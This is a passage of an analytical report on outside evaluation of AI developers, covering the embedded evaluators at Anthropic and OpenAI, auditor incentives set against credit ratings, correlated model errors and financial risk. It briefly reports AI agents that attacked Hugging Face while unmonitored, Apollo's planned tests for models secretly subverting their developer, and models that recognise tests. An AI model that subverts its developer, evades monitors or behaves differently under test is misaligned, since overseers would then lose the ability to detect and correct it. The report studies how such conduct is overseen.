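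The companies had other protections, including the right to withdraw without METR disclosing it, as long as they had not yet approved the use of their confidential information. If ten companies join such a study, three of them have serious problems, and two of those three drop out, readers will see one troubled company out of eight instead of three out of ten. This is another form of rating shopping, because readers never learn about the missing results.

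METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it contested. It also said it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is normal caution, but it would bias the report if METR were less strict with flattering ones. METR also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies, which a customer choosing between them would want.

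### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The negotiations were difficult, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. But a trade secret, such as how a company trained a model, can also be evidence about the model's risks.

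Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* give more details. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and thezvi describe OpenAI's terms with Apollo, which are the easiest to compare with Anthropic's.

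| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Code, data and model versions needed to test agreed claims about certain models and periods |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Information it cannot share for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
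| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Only staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can publicly dispute | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, though Apollo can explain the effect |
| Unfavourable findings | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI cannot redact a finding just because it is unfavourable |

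Apollo's work will last four months and lead to two public reports. CNA mentions no end date for METR's work at Anthropic. A fixed period is a disadvantage if the most worrying training run starts after it ends.

The agreements differ most in how they treat conversations with staff. If an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo could publish this only if it found independent evidence or OpenAI formally confirmed it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but could not report what the engineer said. Such a rule is defensible because an engineer might be mistaken. But OpenAI also chooses which engineers Apollo meets, so it influences both what Apollo hears from staff and what Apollo can report.

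Both companies have given up the right to block unfavourable findings, which is a real improvement on the terms METR accepted in June. The remaining weakness is that readers may not see the evidence. If Apollo concludes that training rewarded deception and OpenAI redacts the examples, readers will know the conclusion but will have to trust Apollo's judgement.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is alone in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A reader who sees that outsiders reviewed two chapters could easily assume that both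 reviewers were equally free to criticize.

OpenAI has given each of its four assessors a different task. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers find faults during training. Its findings are mainly for them, although it will publish some. Thezvi considers this close to contract work.

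These four assessors will not check each other's results, because they are examining different things. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for a stronger arrangement, in which each developer gives several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff and full control over what they publish.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Unlike banks, which can neither choose their examiners nor ask them to leave, Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, and no law obliges them to renew the agreements.

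### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with evaluators, it fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's main technical contact during that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Mikita Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to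 outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. The third, Jasmine Wang, said the dismissals would make the remaining staff afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it had uncovered a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the three described in their public letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors.

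Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled. Korbak and OpenAI both connect his dismissal with information he passed on or might have passed on, but they disagree about whether he broke a rule and whether that was the real reason he was dismissed. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. It had not pulled back by November, when it signed a new agreement with METR.

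Evaluation could suffer considerably even if OpenAI was right. An evaluator with access to thousands of files needs employees to point out the ones that matter, and they will be less willing to help if they think a colleague lost his job for it. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A written policy on what employees may tell an assessor would also help, because it would protect staff who follow it and give the company a fair reason to punish those who don't.

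### Hugging Face as an evaluator

Anthropic has also been talking to Hugging Face about evaluating Anthropic's models. Hugging Face knows AI models well and has unusually direct experience of what badly contained agents can do. But in September it agreed to be bought by Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, 2026).

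Nvidia's ownership of Hugging Face is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own standard for evaluators. According to Clubic, that standard requires an evaluator to be independent, with no shares in Anthropic and no financial or operational dependence on it. Nvidia sells chips for AI development and said in November 2025 that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. If Hugging Face found a danger that stopped a large training run, Nvidia could lose chip sales and its investment could fall in value. Nvidia also develops AI models, so Anthropic might hesitate to show its most valuable secrets to an Nvidia subsidiary.

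Hugging Face would be hard to call independent under any standard that considers who owns an evaluator, and a standard that ignored ownership would be easy to evade. Hugging Face could still do useful work if it disclosed the connection, particularly on narrow technical questions whose answers another evaluator could check. Few evaluators would meet the strictest standard of independence. METR owns no part of Anthropic, but it uses free access to developers' models for its own research, which is arguably a mild form of operational dependence.

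### The case for licensed auditors

Developers now choose their own evaluators and negotiate terms with each one. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, wants a more formal system. The policy analyst Keller Scholl describes and criticizes his plan in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The government would decide what outcomes AI systems must achieve and would license private auditors, called independent verification organizations, to check that they do. Developers that chose to take part would need a certificate from one of these auditors, and in return would get partial protection from lawsuits. An auditor that failed to ensure the required outcomes could lose its licence.

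Freedman argues that this would protect technical facts from political decisions about what to require. Elected officials would decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists would determine whether a model meets the standard. Competition should also give auditors a reason to develop better tests. Brundage and colleagues, who also favour private auditors, add that governments may lack the expertise and speed to do all of this work themselves.

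Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a similar system in 2023 in which a private regulator could also penalize a developer. This fixes a serious weakness in Freedman's plan, where an auditor can punish a developer only by refusing a certificate, and would probably lose the client by doing so. A regulator that can impose fines can punish a small violation without giving up its income.

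### Scholl's comparison with the rating agencies

Scholl thinks such auditors would repeat the failure of the credit rating agencies because clients could choose who evaluates them. Before 2008, he says, a bank that could not get an AAA grade from one agency went to a more compliant one, and a developer could do the same with auditors. The successful auditors would then be those that checked the legal minimum quickly and cheaply.

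This is only partly true of today's evaluators. Developers do not pay METR, so it loses no income if a company dislikes its report and turns to a competitor. But it can lose access, which would leave it with much less to publish. A developer therefore has some of the power over an unpaid evaluator that an issuer has over a rating agency. The argument applies more fully to Apollo and the commercial firms, which depend on developers for both money and access.

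Scholl also doubts that customers would insist on strict auditors. Someone who buys a building wants it to meet the fire code because she will suffer if it burns down, but an AI customer may not suffer from the worst things a model could do. A hospital group would care much more if a model invented test results than if it could help a stranger design a weapon. The group might even prefer a developer with a lenient auditor if that developer spent more on useful features. The life insurers that bought overrated private bonds behaved in much this way, since the rating suited them and policyholders carried some of the risk. There is no comparable evidence about AI customers yet.

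Another of Scholl's premises is that auditors' mistakes cost them too little and too late. He mentions a fine of just $745,000 for accountants who had audited the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The rating agencies paid larger penalties, but only years after the financial crisis. S&P agreed to pay about $1.4 billion in 2015 and Moody's about $864 million in 2017 to settle claims over their pre-crisis ratings, and both remain dominant. An AI evaluator's mistakes about common behaviour may come to light much faster, because millions of people use the models. But if the evaluator wrongly concludes that a model cannot help with a biological weapon, the mistake may go unnoticed for years.

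A government licence would not fix these incentives by itself. The SEC had recognized the large rating agencies for decades before the crisis, which made their grades more valuable to issuers but no more accurate. American developers don't currently need an evaluator's certificate to release a model, so the benefit of a favourable report is publicity. Under Freedman's plan, a certificate would also protect a developer from lawsuits, so it would be worth paying for even if nobody believed it, as Partnoy said of credit ratings.

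The obvious remedy is to assign auditors at random. Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. This is his least convincing point, because auditors could compete for a regulator's approval instead of a developer's. For example, a regulator could give more assignments to auditors whose past findings had proved correct. The harder problems are that someone would have to judge the auditors' work, and that random assignment achieves little if only three organizations have the skills to conduct the audits.

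Scholl makes a fair point that facts are no protection from politics, noting that people fight about vaccines even though they are safe. But a government laboratory would face the same problem, so this is not a reason to reject private auditors in particular.

He also oversimplifies the history. Shopping for a single favourable rating could explain only a small part of the downgrades, and paying the agencies independently would not have corrected mistakes that their models shared. AI auditors that nobody could bribe or threaten might still approve a dangerous model if their tests all missed the same problem.

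### Changing the payment and the report

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who also sees a parallel with bond ratings, suggests that companies and governments should pay evaluators from a shared fund. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. With such a fund, a developer could no longer threaten to take its fee to another evaluator, but it would still control evaluators' access unless a law or contract guaranteed it.

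Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for lenient auditors, public disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between AI companies and auditors. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees companies' accountants. Many people listed on the paper work for METR, Apollo, Transluce and other organizations that could gain from more auditing. But self-interest is a less likely explanation for the proposals because they would also restrict those organizations.

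One proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor had to take on trust. Level 1 is the best that evaluators usually achieve now. At this level, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and mostly examines a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet possible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

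Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. By this description, METR's work at Anthropic seems close to level 2, while Apollo's narrower access at OpenAI probably falls between levels 1 and 2. People who never read the contracts could use the levels to see such differences.

A level describes the audit, not the company's safety. An auditor could work at level 2 and find terrible problems. But a busy buyer could easily read "level 2" as a better grade than "level 1", much as investors treat a credit rating as a rough measure of safety. Publishing the level next to the auditor's conclusion would reduce this confusion.

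Evaluators can also write reports around specific claims. OpenAI recommends that a report state which claim a test was designed to examine and what evidence shows that the result is valid. The claim "The model is safe" is too vague to test. An evaluator can try to disprove a narrower claim, such as "These safeguards block known ways of getting help with cyberattacks," and a reader can see that it does not cover biological weapons.

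Apollo Research will organize its work at OpenAI around four claims about subversion, meaning a model secretly working against its developer. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that it would be visible in their reasoning. Apollo wants reports on such work to be public, and its report on OpenAI will also list the questions Apollo could not assess.

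An evaluator can correctly verify a claim about an AI system and still miss a gap in its oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about their plans, so a claim that their reasoning would reveal misbehaviour might have passed in July, even though OpenAI was not running its monitors on those tests. Apollo's reports will be most useful if they also establish whether anyone is monitoring the reasoning.

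### What the law and the White House accord require

California began regulating AI evaluators in 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for independent verification organizations and another that creates a registry of evaluators. As Jefferson Public Radio describes them, neither law requires developers to accept embedded evaluators. Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require embedded evaluators and whether it should define what counts as an adequate audit.

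Requiring assessments by law could backfire. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warns that organizations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to persuade companies to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements can prevent tests that exist only for show. A rule that required only "an audit" would reward the cheapest one. Guaranteeing access and publication would protect the most thorough evaluators. A bill in Congress, the Frontier Act, would make testing a federal requirement.

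For now, the main national commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. They agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit notes that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

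OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. Thezvi thinks they plausibly satisfy the accord, but not Altman's earlier promise of employee-level access, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. He hopes the pilot will lead to that access.

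## Whether many users of AI could be let down at once

A flaw that an evaluator misses does more harm when many people depend on the same model. In 2008, thousands of investors discovered the same hidden weakness in their securities at about the same time, and many were forced to sell. AI users can also share a hidden weakness, because all the customers of one developer use the same few models, but it is much less clear that they could set off anything like those forced sales.

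### When everyone uses the same model

Algorithmic monoculture means that many organizations make decisions with the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every farmer plants the same crop. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use 1,000 unrelated AI models, each with a 1% chance of a dangerous flaw. About ten hospitals will have a problem, and the others can take their patients. If all 1,000 use one such model, there is a 99% chance that none will have a problem and a 1% chance that all of them will. The average number of affected hospitals is ten in both cases, but if the shared model is flawed, no unaffected hospital is left to take patients.

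*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can also do harm when nothing unusual happens. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list. The paper proves that, under two plausible conditions, there is always some level of algorithm accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

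For example, suppose three candidates are worth $100,000, $50,000 and nothing to either firm. Under a standard model of imperfect rankings, if recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time, the average results are:

| | First hire | Second hire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms use their own recruiters | $71,400 | $52,700 | $124,100 |
| Both firms use the algorithm | $73,600 | $50,000 | $123,600 |

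The algorithm improves the first firm's hire, but the firm that hires second has to take the next name on the same list. Its own recruiters would have given it an independent assessment of the candidates.

The loss in this example is less than 0.5%, and it would disappear if the algorithm put the best candidate first 64% of the time. The theorem proves that harm is possible, but not that it is large or has occurred. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the losses in another model of hiring and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a serious risk there.

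In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the common objection that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will miss out whether or not the employers share an algorithm. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many. They take the loss of independent opinions more seriously, although a firm could in principle combine several algorithms into one that is at least as good.

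The reply to the first objection works because the number of jobs is fixed. It offers little comfort about safety, since a faulty model can harm one hospital or many.

### How often different models make the same mistake

A customer might try to avoid monoculture by using models from several developers. This helps only if the models fail on different questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two large sets of multiple-choice answers to measure how often models make the same mistakes. In the first set, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second set, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from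 different companies. Customers who choose the best model from each developer may therefore get less variety than they expect.

Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this by checking how often other models gave the same wrong answers. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and scored agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. They also measured how similarly the models wrote, based on how much a compression program could shorten two models' answers when it processed them together. Agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 among those that wrote least alike. It was almost the same whether or not two models' answers had similar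 meanings.

Even the least similar pairs of models made the same mistakes more often than would be expected by chance. The study did not test whether choosing dissimilar models would give a customer more reliable results.

The overlap can be much greater in a specialized field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

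*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The comparison with humans is also rough, because the human figures come from earlier research.

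The evidence is mixed. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best models, across 62 tasks, while the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. The set of tasks is small, but the result is a good reason not to assume that any two leading models will fail together. A customer who wants a backup model would have to compare it with her current one on her own work.

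### When several AI judges agree

Developers also use AI models to grade other models' answers, and may treat agreement among several judges as strong evidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much such agreement is worth. They gave AI judges pairs of answers for which they already knew the better one, and recorded when the judges made the same mistakes. They then estimated how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information:

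equivalent number of independent judges = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ]

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three count as about 1.4 judges (3 ÷ 2.12). These are the results for three panels on the same 400 pairs:

| Panel | Average accuracy of each judge | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of the majority vote |
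|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The mixed panel had the most independent information, but the three strong judges still gave slightly better verdicts. Variety adds little if it comes from judges who are often wrong. On a second set of 300 pairs, however, the three strong judges were right 71% of the time on average, while their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

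The formula for the chance that two loans both default also gives the chance that two judges are both wrong. If each judge is wrong 8% of the time, both will be wrong on 0.6% of pairs if their errors are independent, and on 4.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.56.

The same correlation would make a second safety test less reassuring. In the earlier example, 10% of products were unsafe, and one pass reduced a buyer's risk to about 2.3%. A pass from a second, independent rater would reduce it to about 0.5%. If the raters' errors had a correlation of 0.56, the second pass would reduce it only to about 1.5%. Nobody has measured this correlation for complete safety evaluations of AI models, so the example only illustrates how large the effect could be. Tests that differ in content can still share a weakness, for example if the model recognizes all of them as tests.

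An AI judge can also mislead in a predictable direction. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models, with each judge treating its own answers as correct. Each judge gave weaker models too much credit, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and gave stronger models too little, because it marked them down when they were right and it was wrong. If a developer used an older model this way to test a newer one for dangerous knowledge, the score could be too low, which a reliable answer key would prevent.

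### Questions that defeat every model

The average correlation between pairs of models does not determine how often all of them fail at once. Suppose questions come in four equally common types. Three models all fail on the first type, and each also fails on one of the other types, a different one for each model. Each model is then wrong on 50% of questions, and any two are both wrong on 25%, as they would be if their errors were independent. But all three are also wrong together on 25% of questions, twice the 12.5% that independence would imply.

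Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for this pattern among 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the mathematics problems in one test, but a calculation based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1% to 2.3%. The calculation used a Gaussian copula, the same bell-curve assumption as the standard CDO models, and Chen makes this comparison too. A customer who relied on the calculation would underestimate by more than half how often all the models fail together.

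This is the closest measured parallel to the rating models of 2008, but it is a preprint by one author at a company, and the result depends on 17 problems out of 330. The true share of such problems could plausibly be between 3% and 8%. A wrong answer in the key would also make every model seem to fail that problem. The practical limit is more certain, because if every model gets the same 5.2% of questions wrong, no method of voting or choosing among their answers can be right more than 94.8% of the time.

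All of these studies measured wrong answers, mostly in tests with known solutions. They are good evidence that different models share mistakes, but none of them observed many organizations suffering serious harm at once.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Users can also all lose access to a model at once, whether or not it has failed. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released days earlier. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, from everyone, according to Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*.

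Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that the demonstration it saw had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, developers would have to stop releasing new leading models almost entirely.

IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that Fable 5 returned after 19 days. Neither outlet describes what customers did in the meantime, so it is unclear how many switched to another developer or had to stop work. The suspension was also a mild test of dependence, because few organizations could have built much around a model in a few days. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had used for two years might be much more disruptive.

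When Fable 5 came back, it had a temporary usage limit and a new filter that Anthropic warned might block some legitimate programming tasks. BridgeMind, a group that runs benchmarks, said the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 because the filter often passed tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified these scores. If they are even roughly right, the June results would have badly misled a customer who relied on them in July, although the product's name had not changed.

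The suspension differed from a financial panic because a customer who leaves Fable 5 does not make it worse for those who stay, whereas an investor who sells a bond lowers its price for the other owners. Customers could still harm each other if millions of them moved to the same competitor in one week and it ran short of computing power. That worry is reasonable, but neither report describes such a shortage with Fable 5.

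### Rules tied to safety scores

The nearest equivalents to rating triggers in AI are the developers' own capability thresholds, but these do not force a customer to do anything.

The order against Fable 5 forced every customer to stop using it, but the order did not depend on a published score. Anthropic's account suggests that a single demonstration was enough to prompt it. Customers therefore could not have prepared for the suspension by watching a score approach a limit, as an investor can when a bond is rated one notch above speculative grade.

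Some proposals would create a closer equivalent. Under Andrew Freedman's plan for licensed auditors, a developer that lost its certificate would also lose some protection from lawsuits. That could suddenly make a model much more expensive to offer. Customers' contracts and insurance policies could contain similar terms, but companies seldom publish them, so it is hard to know how common such terms are.

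Suppose the insurers of 200 hospitals covered mistakes by an AI model only while an approved auditor certified it. If the auditor withdrew the certificate, all 200 hospitals would have to stop using the model or go without cover. Each insurer's rule would be sensible on its own, but so many hospitals needing replacements at once could cause a shortage of staff or of other models. The remedy could be the same as for loan contracts. An insurer could raise its premium after a bad result and give the hospital three months to switch to another model, unless the danger was immediate.

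### Shared models in lending and trading

Banks and investment funds are where shared AI models could most directly repeat the events of 2008. The Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and lend at the wrong price. In trading, AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. The Bank noted that this could happen even if each firm managed its own risks well, as in the earlier example of ten banks with the same risk model.

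These were warnings about the future. The Bank said the use of AI to manage credit risk was still in its infancy overall, and that trading models that act on their own did not yet seem to be widespread. But about half the firms in its 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI they used, so they might not recognize a weakness they shared with competitors.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, found little monitoring of this danger. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey of its members, which received 28 responses from 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. Most of these authorities collected data on how firms used AI, but few collected any on whether AI was making markets move together. The Board also found that financial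 firms apparently made limited use of generative AI for critical functions. That is reassuring about 2025, but authorities could easily miss a change without better data.

Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, said the Bank was using simulations and scenario analysis, with a focus on "herding", in which traders all buy or sell together. The Bank also told the committee in a letter that AI would be a key topic in its supervision of firms that year. Simulations can show that AI agents are capable of herding, but they can't show how much money firms will let those agents control.

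The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) covered dangers that can arise even if banks use different models. AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* quotes the report's warning that AI progress had brought "a significant increase" in risks from cyberattacks and operational failures. The report also warned of a possible bubble in AI shares and of AI companies' increasingly complex and opaque debt, according to *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026). If the companies default on that debt, investors could lose heavily even if every model works as intended.

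### Ratings of data-centre debt

Some of the money for AI comes from American life insurers, whose capital charges depend on credit ratings. Lucas (2026), in *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure*, relays a Financial Times report that insurers have invested in data centres that were rated investment grade before construction was finished. Most of the ratings are private. In June 2026, the NAIC, the insurance regulators' association, was reviewing whether they were justified.

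According to one of the newspaper's sources, the NAIC will examine whether the tenants can pay, when they can leave their leases, and whether the construction companies have a record of delays and cost overruns. These are sensible questions about a building that has not yet earned any rent, and the review is not evidence that the ratings are wrong.

Lucas reports that the NAIC can override a rating that differs from its own assessment by more than three notches. If so, a data centre rated BBB+ could keep its grade even if the NAIC thought it deserved BB+, which is three notches lower and below investment grade. Drexler and Polacek estimated that the safer private ratings were also inflated by about three notches, so the power might leave much of that inflation uncorrected.

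Data-centre loans could also fail together. If one AI company rents ten data centres in ten states, its bankruptcy could stop the rent on all of them, so an insurer that owns debt on those buildings may be less diversified than it thinks. Even with ten different tenants, a fall in demand for AI could hurt all of them at once, much as falling house prices hurt borrowers across the country.

An AI company's safety results could then affect the credit rating of its landlord's debt. Suppose a developer rents a data centre to run a new model, and a failed safety test or a government order keeps that model off the market for a year. The developer loses revenue and may struggle to pay the rent, so the insurer that bought the landlord's debt could lose money because of test results it never read. This is only a possibility, and a rich tenant could easily keep paying. A lease that let the tenant leave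 early would make the loss more likely, so the NAIC has good reason to read the exit clauses.
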